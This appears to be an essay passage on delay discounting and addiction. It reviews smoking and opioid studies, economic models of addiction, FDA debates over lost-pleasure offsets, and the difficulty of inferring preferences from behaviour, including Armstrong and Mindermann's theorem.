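This overlap makes it hard to call steep discounting a bias only in addicted people. Many non-smokers have the same k as a typical smoker, so if a k of that size is a mistake, those non-smokers are making it too. Yet we don't usually say that they are wrong about what they want when they spend their wages quickly.

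### Whether the impatience came first

Comparisons between groups can't show whether impatient people take up drugs or drugs make people impatient. *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood* (Dali, Poulton and colleagues, 2025) investigated this using data on 1,668 young people in France, Ireland, England and Germany. They completed the Monetary Choice Questionnaire at 14, 16, 18 and 22, though not everyone took part each time. The share of those tested who had never smoked fell from 75 per cent at age 14 to 24 per cent at age 22, while the share who smoked daily rose from 2 per cent to 20 per cent.

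People who discounted more steeply were only slightly more likely to start smoking. The typical 14-year-old had a k of about 0.0095 a day and so valued 100 received in 30 days at 78 now. Someone with a k about 2.7 times as high valued it at 56 and was only 7 per cent more likely to move from never smoking to occasional smoking in any given period.

Discounting did not significantly predict the next step, from occasional to daily smoking, but this does not show that impatience stops mattering once people have tried cigarettes. The estimated increase in risk was 9 per cent, slightly larger than for starting, with a margin of error from a 1 per cent decrease to a 21 per cent increase. Dali and colleagues also found that people who discounted more steeply at the outset later increased their smoking more.

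In Dali and colleagues' study, however, smoking did not predict later changes in discounting. The review *Time-discounting and tobacco smoking* reports that Audrain-McGovern and colleagues had found the same in an earlier study of 947 young people, in which each standard deviation of steeper discounting raised the odds of starting to smoke by 11 per cent. These results are evidence against the idea that smoking makes people impatient, but they aren't conclusive. Dali and colleagues' estimates of smoking's effect were very imprecise, and most of the daily smokers in their study had fewer than ten cigarettes a day, so decades of heavy smoking could still have an effect.

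In *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* (2020), Kräplin, Höfler and colleagues tested 338 adults in Dresden aged 19 to 27 and interviewed 312 of them again a year later. Some had an alcohol or tobacco disorder, some had problems such as excessive internet use, and some had neither. Steeper discounting predicted an increase in the number of symptoms of alcohol or tobacco disorder, but the association was small, at 0.12 on a scale that works like a correlation. The evidence that discounting predicted how much people drank or smoked was weak, which fits Amlung and colleagues' finding about severity.

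The symptoms in such a diagnosis include trying and failing to cut down. Steep discounters may therefore smoke against their own plans more often than other people do, rather than simply wanting more cigarettes. That would be a better reason to correct their preferences than steep discounting itself. But Kräplin and colleagues counted all the symptoms together, so their result can't show whether steep discounters fail to cut down more often.

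Studies of gamblers also help test whether drugs cause steep discounting, because gambling doesn't require taking a drug. In *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions*, Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues (2021) found a difference in discounting of d = 0.82 between people with gambling disorder and comparison groups, which is larger than MacKillop and colleagues' figure for addictions in general. The difference for video gaming was 0.89, but it fell below 0.6 without one unusual study. For internet and smartphone use it was 0.16, which could easily be chance. Steep discounting can therefore accompany an addiction without a drug causing it, although years of gambling might also change how people think about money.

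Results for people who have stopped using a drug are less consistent. *Impulsivity and Cigarette Smoking* (Bickel, Odum and Madden, 1999) found that ex-smokers discounted money about as steeply as people who had never smoked, and less steeply than current smokers. Either smoking raises discounting and the effect wears off, or smokers who discount less steeply are better at quitting. The long-term studies support the second explanation. Heroin users may be different. In another study, 30 methadone patients who had not used illegal drugs for two years discounted as steeply as 30 patients who still did, and both groups discounted more steeply than people who were not patients. But the abstinent patients were still taking an opioid every day, so the study can't show what happens to discounting once opioid use ends.

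Overall, the evidence on smoking favours the view that steep discounting precedes the first cigarette. This makes it harder to identify a smoker's idealised preferences by asking what they wanted before tobacco affected them, since many would have been impatient already. The preferences of 14-year-olds would be a strange standard in any case. *Longitudinal Associations Among Socioeconomic Status, Delay Discounting, and Substance Use in Adolescence* reports that some researchers find that discounting declines through adolescence, while others find that it stays level. A smoker who started at 15 might therefore have become more patient with age anyway.

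### The same people before and after a dose

Even if steep discounting precedes addiction, it can still vary from day to day. Giordano and colleagues tested this with 13 patients who were taking buprenorphine, an opioid medication that prevents withdrawal. Clinic staff gave each patient five daily doses at once, enough to prevent withdrawal for about four days. On the fifth day, the patient did the choice task either two hours after a new dose or just before it, while in mild withdrawal. Each patient completed four sessions in each state.

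Patients discounted both money and heroin more steeply in withdrawal. These were the delays at which each reward lost half its value:

| Reward | Two hours after a dose | In mild withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 62 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Heroin worth $1,000 | 21 weeks | 12 weeks |

The patients' discount rate for money, k, was nearly twice as high when they were in withdrawal. They also discounted heroin more steeply than money, and $1,000 more steeply than $10,000, so no single k describes how impatient a person is.

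A change of this size could reverse a smoker's decision. Suppose a smoker who has recently had a cigarette gives the illness a weight of 0.75. The 15 units of harm then count as 11.25, which outweighs the 10 units of pleasure, so the smoker plans to abstain. If k rises as much as it did for the patients' $1,000, the weight falls to about 0.61, the harm counts as 9.2, and the smoker smokes. The smoker breaks the plan because k has changed, even though the formula has no present bias.

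Another 13 people dropped out of the study or had to leave, many because they kept using opioids. Giordano and colleagues thought this made little difference because those who left and those who finished had similar ages and histories of heroin use, but the people who couldn't stay abstinent may be those most affected by withdrawal. The rewards were also imaginary, and the researchers asked patients to choose as they would have when they were using heroin, so some answers may have depended on memory.

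The same six researchers used real choices in *Altered states*, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*. Thirteen people on buprenorphine chose between sums of money and an extra dose in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The median person valued the extra dose at $35 just after a dose and at $60 just before one, when they were craving. When the extra dose was available immediately, people who were craving valued it at $75.

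Delay discounting can't explain the gap between $35 and $60, because the wait was five days in both cases. The researchers concluded that people who have just had a dose underestimate how strongly they will want the next one. Nearly everyone who is willing to correct preferences at all would correct this mistaken forecast.

The correction doesn't necessarily favour abstaining, though. Suppose the smoker made the estimate of 10 units just after a cigarette, and it was too low by the same ratio as $35 to $60. The cigarette would then be worth about 17 units during the craving, more than the full 15 units of harm, so even someone who cared equally about every part of their life would smoke it. But much of that value would be relief from a craving that earlier cigarettes had caused and that this one might prolong. A smoker deciding whether to quit would have to compare whole months with and without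 cigarettes, because the figure for a single cigarette could be misleading.

People who are craving seem to be better judges of what the next dose will be worth than people who have just had one, so calmness alone may not justify giving more weight to the preferences people have after a dose. Craving does not obviously make them better judges of how much a payment in a year or an illness in thirty years should count, since they learn nothing new about either from withdrawal. A fair correction might have to take the value of the cigarette from their preferences while craving and the weight of the illness from their preferences after a dose. We would still need a reason to think that the weight they give the illness when calmer is right.

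The few early studies of how craving affects the value of things unrelated to drugs gave conflicting results. In a later experiment, 29 methadone patients bid for snacks and other goods soon after a dose and again about a day after one. When they craved opioids more, they bid more for things they associated with drug use, but not for other things they found equally desirable. This suggests that craving directs people towards the drug without making them want everything more. It also makes Giordano and colleagues' result for money hard to interpret, because money buys heroin. They pointed out that their patients would have discounted money and heroin equally if the patients had treated the two as the same thing, but allowed that money might be a partial substitute.

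Impatience also varies over longer periods. Researchers measured discounting every week or two, for up to seven months, in people starting medication for opioid addiction. Their discounting changed over the course of treatment, while that of people outside treatment stayed stable. It peaked around the times when patients used illegal drugs. This doesn't show whether impatience led to the drug use or followed from it, but it suggests that a k measured once, around the time of drug use, is poor evidence of what a patient wants in general.

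### Whether people can become more patient

If steep discounting comes from failing to imagine the future, as Sidgwick's account of the champagne drinker suggests, helping people to imagine it should make them more patient. *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use* (Chen, Wang and Fan, 2026) reviews 21 studies that tried this. It also describes an early study in which researchers asked people to list ten events that would happen in their lives. Healthy people listed events about five years away on average, and heroin users listed events about nine days away.

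In a technique called episodic future thinking, a person describes events they are looking forward to, such as a holiday in a month's time. Researchers then remind them of each event while they choose between money now and money after the same delay. In a study of 18 cocaine users, this made people discount less steeply, and other researchers have had similar results with users of nicotine, alcohol, cannabis and heroin.

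Drug use often falls too. In one study, people with alcohol use disorder received text messages twice a day reminding them to imagine their events, and they drank less each day. In another, many participants didn't keep up the exercises.

It is much less clear that people use less of a drug *because* they have become more patient. Chen and colleagues note that few researchers have tested whether the change in discounting comes first and accounts for the change in use. In some studies, drug use or demand for the drug fell without any reliable change in discounting.

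When people pictured the harm a drug might do, or their own health goals, their demand for the drug fell more than when they imagined general events. But their discounting didn't fall more, and in one study it rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that frightening images can make people more impulsive.

These results raise a difficulty for full-information theories. Picturing a drug's consequences is close to what Sidgwick and Brandt asked for, and it seems to weaken the desire for the drug. A smoker who did this might find the cigarette less attractive, or the illness worse, and decide to abstain while still giving later harm a weight of 0.6. Accurate imagination would then have changed what the smoker wants without making them more patient.

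Picturing a holiday makes people more patient, but it gives a smoker no information about cigarettes or lung disease, so it fails Sobel's condition that a correction should give a more accurate impression of the options. If we disregard choices influenced by craving, we need a reason not to disregard choices influenced by a pleasant daydream. One possible reason is that heroin users who think only nine days ahead leave out most of their lives, and that thinking about any later event helps them remember the rest. That would justify the exercise as a way to get people to consider the future at all, but it would not show that the lower discount rate is the correct one.

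Chen and colleagues mention another possibility, which is to train working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once. In one study, this training made adolescents from poorer families less impulsive in their choices. It is more plausibly a correction than imagining a holiday is, because it improves a general ability and doesn't direct attention to anything in particular. However, this result doesn't show that the training would make addicted people more patient, or that becoming more patient would lead them to use less of the drug.

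## What an addicted person prefers, and the dispute over tobacco rules

We can't tell from how steeply smokers discount whether they would rather not smoke. Suppose a smoker resolves in the morning to quit, throws away the packet, and buys another at lunchtime. Several models of addiction fit this behaviour, but they imply different things about what the smoker prefers and which of these acts, if any, was a mistake. US officials had to take a position on this when they tried to put a dollar value on the enjoyment people lose if a rule leads them to stop smoking.

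### Addiction as a consistent plan

In "A Theory of Rational Addiction" (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy assumed that addicted people plan their consumption over a whole lifetime and then carry out the plan. In their model, smoking builds up a stock of habit, which makes the smoker worse off through tolerance and ill health but makes the next cigarette worth more. The smoker knows that smoking today will increase tomorrow's desire to smoke, and takes this into account before lighting up. Levy, Norton and Smith (2016), in *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, point out that the theory can explain behaviour that looks irrational, such as binges, heavier use in stressful times, and quitting all at once instead of gradually.

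In this model, impatience isn't an error. People who discount the future steeply are more likely to become addicted, so the steadily impatient smoker in the earlier example fits the model well. If such smokers know the facts, a tax that makes them smoke less can only make them worse off. The model can explain the smoker who bought another packet at lunchtime only if that smoker had learned something since the morning, or if a change in circumstances had altered what smoking was worth.

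Smokers do look ahead to some extent. In 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found that people cut down after a state passed a cigarette tax but before it took effect. But the original model doesn't allow for regret, and many smokers regret having started. In 1995 Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos allowed for it by assuming that people don't know how easily they get addicted until they have tried the drug. Some get hooked and regret trying it, even though it was a sensible choice given what they knew.

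On average, these smokers' forecasts about quitting are too optimistic, which bad luck alone wouldn't explain. *Valuing Regulations Affecting Addictive or Habitual Goods* (Cutler, Jessup and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 55 per cent of high-school seniors who smoked daily said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 24 per cent had quit by then. In a survey from 2010–11, 39 per cent of adult smokers thought they would be somewhat likely to succeed if they tried to quit in the next six months, and another 24 per cent thought it very likely, but only 5 to 10 per cent of attempts succeed.

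Correcting these forecasts could keep a teenager from starting to smoke, but it could also lead an adult smoker to stop trying to quit.

### Smoking more than one planned

Gruber and Kőszegi kept the stock of habit from Becker and Murphy's model but added present bias. In their model, a smoker smokes more than planned, which makes the next day's cigarette harder to resist. They judge welfare by the person's long-run preferences, so they count the lunchtime purchase as the mistake.

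They call the harm that smokers do to their own later selves an internality, by analogy with the externalities that people impose on others. A tax can correct it. In the earlier example, the present-biased smoker counts 15 units of harm as 9. A tax worth 6 units, paid at once, reduces the pleasure of smoking from 10 units to 4. The smoker then abstains, because the harm outweighs the pleasure by 5 units, as it would for an untaxed person with no present bias. The tax therefore helps this smoker, although it would only hurt the smoker in Becker and Murphy's model.

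Some evidence favours Gruber and Kőszegi. In 2005 Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that higher cigarette taxes increased happiness among people likely to smoke, which is hard to explain if smokers plan consistently. But cutting down ahead of a tax fits both models, since present-biased people also care about the future. Levy and colleagues conclude that no test clearly distinguishes them, and that most of the evidence for inconsistent discounting comes from people in general rather than smokers.

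Smokers who would pay to restrict themselves are better evidence. In the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account into which they paid money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Eleven per cent of the smokers offered the account signed up. After six months, smokers who had received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of quitting by roughly 27 percentage points.

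A consistent planner has no reason to sign such a contract, since it can only cost them money. So at least some smokers don't fit Becker and Murphy's model. Any one person's signature is harder to interpret, because someone who overestimates their chance of quitting expects to get the deposit back and may sign because the contract seems free. The 89 per cent who didn't sign may have been naive, content to smoke, or short of cash.

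### Use that a cue triggers

Bernheim and Rangel's 2004 model explains the lunchtime purchase without any unusual discounting. They suppose people decide in either a cold mode or a hot one. In the cold mode, people weigh everything properly, including the risk of entering the hot mode. Cues such as the smell of smoke can push them into the hot mode, where they take the drug regardless of their preferences. Past use makes them more sensitive to cues. People can avoid cues by, say, staying away from a bar or entering a clinic, and they may do so even when it means giving up a lot.

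Bernheim and Rangel call drug use a mistake only when a person uses in the hot mode but would have chosen not to in the cold mode. Someone in the cold mode may also choose to smoke, and they don't count that as a mistake. They treat cold-mode preferences as the standard of welfare, which is why their later criterion leaves out choices made near drug cues.

Relapses that follow a cue, sometimes after years of abstinence, support the model, as does research suggesting that addictive drugs disrupt the brain system that learns to predict rewards. But addicted people respond to incentives. Clinics that reward drug-free urine tests with vouchers get many patients to abstain, which would be surprising if cues simply overrode preferences. Bernheim and Rangel could reply that the vouchers work in the cold mode, by giving patients a reason to avoid cues. That may be right, but it makes the two modes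 hard to tell apart from outside, and a government would need to know how much smoking happens in each. A tax might deter little hot-mode smoking while taking more money from the people it was meant to help. Cutler and colleagues set the model aside as too hard to use for policy.

### Bargaining with one's later selves

Ainslie's explanation starts from the hyperbolic discount curve. Because preferences reverse as a reward comes close, he treats a person as a series of selves with partly conflicting interests. No self can bind the next, but they can still cooperate if each takes its own choice as a sign of what later selves will do.

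The idea also works with the β-δ numbers. For the present-biased smoker, today's cigarette alone is a net gain of 1. Now suppose the smoker believes that smoking today means smoking tomorrow too, and that abstaining today means abstaining tomorrow. Seen from today, tomorrow's cigarette is a loss of 3, so the two together are a net loss of 2 and the smoker abstains. The same belief doesn't lead the steadily impatient smoker to abstain, because for that smoker tomorrow's cigarette is a gain of 0.6, which makes smoking more attractive.

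A personal rule such as "I don't smoke" works by linking choices in this way. The rule is fragile because the smoker can nearly always find a reason why this cigarette is an exception. If the exception damages their confidence in the rule, they have less to lose by smoking the next time, which would explain why a single lapse so often leads to a full relapse.

Ainslie's account has no true self whose preferences could serve as the standard. The self that wants the cigarette really wants it, and the long-range self can also go wrong, as when a person's rules about food become so strict that they ruin their life. On this view, an error is at most a failed bargain between these selves. In 2001 Kirby and Guastello found that students waited for larger rewards more often when one decision covered a whole series of choices. Ainslie and John Monterosso found the same in rats two years later. These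 experiments show that linking choices increases patience, but it is harder to establish whether smokers who quit link their choices themselves, as the experimenters did for the students and rats.

### Wanting a drug without liking it

All four models assume that a person who seeks a cigarette gets something worth having from it, even if the drawbacks outweigh it. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have questioned this. In 1993 they proposed that addictive drugs sensitise the dopamine-based brain system that makes people want things, without becoming any more pleasant.

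The evidence comes mostly from animals. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stop seeking food and will starve without help, but they still lick their lips as usual when someone puts sugar in their mouths. In a small 1991 experiment, former heroin users worked for injections of morphine at a dose so low that they reported no more pleasure than from a placebo.

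If smokers are like this, they enjoy smoking less than their choices suggest. Suppose the 10 units in the earlier example measure how strongly the smoker wants the cigarette, while the pleasure is only 4. Then even the steadily impatient smoker, who counts the harm as 9, is mistaken to smoke if pleasure is their goal. This is a reason to correct that smoker's choice without calling impatience an error.

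It is unclear how far apart wanting and liking are in ordinary smokers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed studies of experimental cigarettes in *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes*, its economic analysis of a proposed limit on nicotine. Smokers liked the cigarettes less as the nicotine level fell, and they rated cigarettes more highly when told the cigarettes contained nicotine, whether or not this was true. So liking seems to depend on both nicotine and the expectation of it, and smokers don't simply crave something they no longer enjoy.

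### How much lost enjoyment should count

US agencies must compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. When a rule leads someone to quit smoking, they gain health but lose the enjoyment they got from cigarettes. The utility offset is the share of the health gain that this loss cancels. Keeping the cigarette from the present-biased smoker prevents 15 units of harm and takes away 10 units of pleasure, so the offset is 67 per cent if we set β to 1. For the steadily impatient smoker, the harm counts as only 9 units, so the offset is 111 per cent and the rule leaves them worse off.

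In general, the offset for people on the verge of quitting is the share of the harm that they already take into account. Someone who gives the harm 60 per cent of its proper weight and only just prefers to smoke must get enjoyment worth about 60 per cent of the harm. Economists who think smokers are nearly rational therefore arrive at larger offsets than those who think smokers ignore most of the harm.

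In November 2010 the FDA proposed graphic warning labels for cigarette packets and halved its estimate of the health benefits, citing work by the economist David Cutler. Levy and colleagues report that anti-smoking groups and an expert for the tobacco industry attacked the figure.

In the final rule of June 2011, the FDA used several figures instead. Gruber and Kőszegi had put the health cost of a pack of cigarettes at $30.45, and the tax that would correct present bias at $2.17 on average. On those numbers, smokers overlook only about 7 per cent of the health cost, so the offset is 93 per cent. Gruber had later suggested that the right tax might be between $5 and $10, because the earlier work assumed only limited present bias. The midpoint of $7.50 gave an offset of 76 per cent. An economist who had long studied smoking suggested an offset of 10 per cent in a public comment.

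The FDA also tried to avoid the offset by asking what smokers would pay to quit. It estimated that people interested in a programme to help them quit would pay an average of $175 for it, and that about 15 per cent of participants quit for good. That makes quitting worth $175/0.15, or $1,167, which is $1,444 after adjusting for inflation. The FDA regarded this as a lower limit, partly because it includes only the errors that smokers recognise and act on, which leaves out naive smokers.

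For its main estimate, the FDA took the midpoint between its highest and lowest results. This implies an offset of slightly more than half, but the FDA didn't claim that any single figure was right. (Cutler and colleagues attribute a "best guess" of 50 per cent to the 2011 rule, but that figure comes from the 2010 proposal.) A federal court blocked the labels in 2012 because the FDA had not shown that they would reduce smoking, so the court never considered the offset.

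In April 2014, when the FDA proposed to regulate cigars and electronic cigarettes, it applied a higher discount, cutting the health gains it counted by 70 per cent. It put the cost of one version of the rule at $592 million and the value of a year of life at $335,327. To cover its cost, the rule had to save 5,885 years of life, rather than the 1,765 it would have needed without the discount.

In a public comment, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) traced the 30 per cent discount to a range of 16 to 33 per cent in Gruber and Kőszegi's work. Another UCSF comment (2014) objected that the FDA gave no empirical justification for such a large discount. Gruber told Begley, a Reuters reporter, that the FDA had misapplied his work, because most smokers get addicted as teenagers, before they fully understand the consequences.

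Economists then argued for figures near both ends of the range. The government economists Elizabeth Ashley, Clark Nardinelli and Rosemarie Lavaty argued in 2015 that lost enjoyment cancels at least two-thirds of the health gain. Chaloupka, Warner and colleagues, including Gruber and the game theorist Thomas Schelling, concluded in *An evaluation of the FDA's analysis of the costs and benefits* (2014) that "nearly all of the 'lost pleasure' from tobacco use" should be left out (quoted in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Top Economists Tell FDA Its…*). They argued that most smokers start young and regret it, and that many smoke mainly to avoid withdrawal.

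Their argument is convincing for people whom a rule stops from ever starting, since they never acquire the habit that makes cigarettes valuable. It is weaker for people who already smoke, because someone can regret having started and still miss cigarettes after quitting. Relief from withdrawal is also a real benefit, and a rule that leads people to quit makes them go through withdrawal. Warner himself had once written with David Mendez that smokers get much more from cigarettes than relief from withdrawal, including relaxation, better concentration and companionship. The FDA cited that passage in its 2011 rule.

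### Taking well-informed smokers as the standard

Cutler and colleagues tried to measure the lost enjoyment without first determining how biased smokers are. They looked for smokers who were probably well informed and rational, estimated what cigarettes were worth to them, and applied the result to all other smokers. They divided smokers in two ways, using a US survey from 2010–11.

| | By dependence | By age and education |
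|---|---|---|
| More rational smokers | First cigarette more than half an hour after waking | Aged 30 to 45 with a four-year degree |
| Less rational smokers | First cigarette within half an hour of waking | Over 45, or aged 30 to 45 without a degree |
| Share in the more rational group | 56% | 6% |
| Packs a year, more rational | 152 | 162 |
| Packs a year, less rational | 327 | 250 |

Smoking soon after waking is a common sign of nicotine dependence, so dividing smokers by this sign is meant to identify those whose smoking owes less to addiction. The graduates began smoking after the health risks were well known, and Cutler and colleagues thought they were educated enough to judge those risks and had the means to act on their judgement.

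The next step is to estimate what 327 packs a year would be worth to a non-dependent smoker. In one of the paper's cases, a pack costs $5.43 in the shop and does $80 of damage to health. A rational smoker keeps buying until the last pack is worth its full cost, about $85. Cutler and colleagues used earlier research on how smokers respond to prices to calculate that this cost would have to fall by about $14 before non-dependent smokers bought as many packs as dependent ones. The 327th pack is therefore worth about $72 to a non-dependent smoker. Multiplying that by 327 gives a loss from quitting of $23,400 a year. The same calculation with the graduates gives $19,600.

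Pricing every pack at the value of the last one understates the loss a little. The earlier packs are worth more on the paper's straight-line demand curve, and including that extra value would raise the estimate from $23,400 to about $27,600.

The result depends much more on how long the loss lasts. Suppose a cigarette adds 10 units to a smoker's day and the habit takes 8 away. On the first day without cigarettes the smoker is 10 units worse off, but once the habit has faded they are only 2 units worse off. Cutler and colleagues calculate that the loss cancels 3 to 4 per cent of the health gain for a 35-year-old if all of it ends within a year, but 20 to 25 per cent if it falls to half in the second year and stays at a quarter from then on.

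On the same figures, a loss that never faded would cancel roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the health gain, which is close to the offsets that Cutler and colleagues were trying to replace. So the disagreement with Ashley and her co-authors may be less about how rational smokers are than about how much former smokers miss cigarettes.

Cutler and colleagues give several reasons to think the loss from quitting mostly fades. They treat withdrawal like a spell of clinical anxiety that is worst in the first month and gone after a year, and they assume that people fail many times before they succeed. Valued like other illnesses, withdrawal amounts to a loss of about $12,500, or $18,600 if it is as bad as depression. This is about half to three-quarters of the total loss from quitting, which their central estimate puts at $25,000. Part of the remainder may also be temporary, since people miss smoking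 at their usual times and places. They also expect that most people who quit because of a new rule won't miss cigarettes for long.

One study they cite suggests instead that cigarettes have some lasting value to people who give them up for their health. Emily Oster and colleagues followed people at risk of Huntington's disease, which usually kills before old age, so people who have it lose less by smoking. Among those who had ever smoked, the smoking rate was 69 per cent higher in people who learned that they had the disease than in people who learned that they didn't. However, people who have just had such bad news may also smoke to calm their nerves.

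### What the comparison assumes

The method works only if the two groups would value cigarettes equally without their mistakes. Someone who smokes within minutes of waking may have become more addicted because they enjoyed nicotine more from the start. Graduates may smoke less because they have pleasanter jobs and other ways to relax. Adjusting for demographic differences reduced the gap between dependent and non-dependent smokers only from 175 packs a year to 154, and it couldn't account for differences in taste that the survey didn't measure.

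Patience raises a similar problem, since many smokers seem to have discounted the future steeply before their first cigarette. If some people in the less rational group discount at a high but constant rate and are not present-biased, the method replaces their attitude to time with other people's. Anyone who accepts constant discounting as a taste should object to that.

The rationality of the benchmark smokers is also doubtful. Half of the graduates who smoked said they were seriously considering quitting within six months, which is odd if they were already smoking the amount that suited them. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that some people will be in the wrong group, and argue that this makes the groups look more alike and so overstates the loss from quitting. Their argument is fair as a reply about misclassified smokers, but it does not address differences in taste.

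Even so, the approach has an advantage over asking what a perfect reasoner would want, because the benchmark smokers are real people whose behaviour we can observe. It is most persuasive about starting to smoke. Among people aged 30 to 45, about 7 per cent of graduates smoked, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. Cutler and colleagues infer that the extra people who start get little from smoking that they couldn't have got elsewhere, and assign no lost enjoyment to anyone whom a rule stops from starting. In *Valuing Utility Offsets to Regulations Affecting Addictive or Habitual Goods*, a version for the US health department, Cutler, Jessup and colleagues (2015) say that Ashley and her co-authors left this group out of their analysis.

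Levy and colleagues would drop the offset altogether. They see no reason to add up health gains and then subtract pleasure, when a rational person's demand for cigarettes already reflects both. On their approach, the economist estimates how far bias raises what smokers are willing to pay for a pack, and calls this amount b. If demand falls by m packs for each extra dollar, a tax of t dollars changes smokers' welfare by

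½ × m × t × (2b − t)

apart from the tax money itself, which goes to the government. The gain is greatest when the tax equals the bias, and it turns into a loss once the tax is more than twice the bias. With Gruber and Kőszegi's $2.17, a tax above $4.34 a pack would do harm, but with Gruber's later $7.50 the limit would be $15. The formula works whatever causes the bias, so the economist doesn't have to choose between present bias, hot modes and false beliefs. Somebody still has to say how large b is, though, and that is what the dispute was about.

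### What the FDA does now

The FDA has stopped using a standard offset. In its May 2016 analysis of the final rule on cigars and electronic cigarettes, it considered only how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs. It did much the same for new cigarette warning labels in *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020), finding that the labels would cover their costs if the information were worth about one cent a pack.

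In January 2025 the FDA proposed cutting the nicotine in cigarettes to a level that causes little or no addiction. Its analysis puts a value on withdrawal but not on any lasting loss of enjoyment, because the FDA considers the methods too uncertain to show even whether smokers would lose or gain. The FDA notes that about 68 per cent of adult smokers in 2022 wanted to quit and 53 per cent had tried in the past year, while fewer than 9 per cent had succeeded. It also cites a survey in which more than 80 per cent of smokers reported high or very high discontent about their smoking. The FDA takes this regret as confirmation that smokers' choices don't match their experience. Regret and failed attempts are good evidence of conflict, but they don't show how much a smoker enjoys cigarettes.

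The FDA also argues that no reasonable figure for lost enjoyment would change its conclusion. It estimates the benefits at $30.6 trillion over 40 years. Even if lost enjoyment cancelled 93 per cent of that, as the highest estimate from 2011 would imply, about $2 trillion would remain, far more than the other costs it estimates. The conclusion would fail only if lost enjoyment cancelled nearly all of the benefits or exceeded them, which would require most smokers to be informed, consistent and content with their habit, like the steadily impatient smoker. Smokers' failed predictions about quitting make that unlikely, but the rule would also apply to the smokers who do fit that description.

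## Whether preferences and biases can be told apart from behaviour

We can't find out how many smokers are content with their habit just by watching people smoke. What people do depends both on what they want and on how they decide, and many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour. Economists call this an identification problem.

### A third smoker

Suppose a third smoker doesn't discount the future but believes the illness will do 9 units of harm when it will really do 15.

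| | Cigarette in hand | One period ahead | In hand, knowing the harm is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased smoker | 10 against 9: smokes | 6 against 9: plans to abstain | 10 against 9: smokes |
| Steadily impatient smoker | 10 against 9: smokes | 6 against 5.4: plans to smoke | 10 against 9: smokes |
| Misinformed smoker | 10 against 9: smokes | 10 against 9: plans to smoke | 10 against 15: abstains |

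The misinformed smoker and the steadily impatient smoker make the same plans about the cigarette, and both smoke it. Yet almost everyone who would correct preferences at all would correct the misinformed smoker's false belief, while many would leave the impatient smoker's steady discounting alone.

We can distinguish the two smokers by telling both the truth, provided they believe it. Someone who keeps smoking after reading a leaflet may be impatient or may distrust the leaflet, so we would also have to ask what they now believe. Another test is to offer each smoker 10 units of pleasure today or 12 tomorrow, without any illness. The misinformed smoker waits, while the steadily impatient one takes the 10, because 12 tomorrow is worth only 7.2 to them now. But this test assumes that people discount illness as they discount pleasure, and discount rates for health and money are only weakly related.

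Advance plans distinguish the present-biased smoker from the other two, so a signed commitment contract is useful evidence. But a broken plan can have causes other than present bias. A smoker who believes in advance that the harm is 15, but persuades themselves that it is 9 once they have a cigarette in hand, would make and break the same plan without discounting anything.

### More unknowns than observations

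Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices. Both groups usually assume that people maximise an expected total of discounted rewards. An observer sees how often a person takes each action in each situation, and has to infer the rewards, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. With two situations and two actions, the observer has two numbers from which to infer, by Rawat and Rust's count, 11 unknowns. Setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it always fits the choices perfectly, whatever the person really wants.

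Researchers therefore add assumptions. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An economist who assumed this would conclude that the misinformed smoker was impatient. Other researchers assume that they already know a person's rewards. A 2025 study recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve by assuming that a server wants to win the game, which hardly anyone would dispute. Experiments can also help. In 2021 Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences.

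### Planners and rewards

These methods assume that people choose reasonably well by their own standards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer could infer without that assumption.

They describe a person with three mathematical objects. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. A policy π lists what the person does in every situation. A planner p turns the reward function into the policy, and includes all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A planner and a reward function fit the person's behaviour if

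p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Three pairs fit any behaviour, including a smoker's:

- **A rational planner with a reward function R** that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The smoker wants every cigarette they light and wants to break every resolution they break.
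- **An anti-rational planner with −R.** The smoker hates doing all these things and always chooses what they want least.
- **An indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere.** The smoker wants nothing and lights up as a kind of reflex.

The second pair is an example of a general construction. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that produces from R the policy p would produce from −R. Then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R, because the two minus signs cancel.

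More observation wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If we count speech as behaviour, that includes what the smoker would say about wanting to quit. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, contrasts this with physics, where we can use either of two theories that make identical predictions. Someone who wants to help a smoker has to know whether to hand over the cigarettes or take them away. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the helper does, there is a reward function under which the helper's shortfall is at least half the worst possible one.

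### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's whole policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The three strange pairs are close to the simplest possible, because each is a copy of the policy with a few lines of code added.

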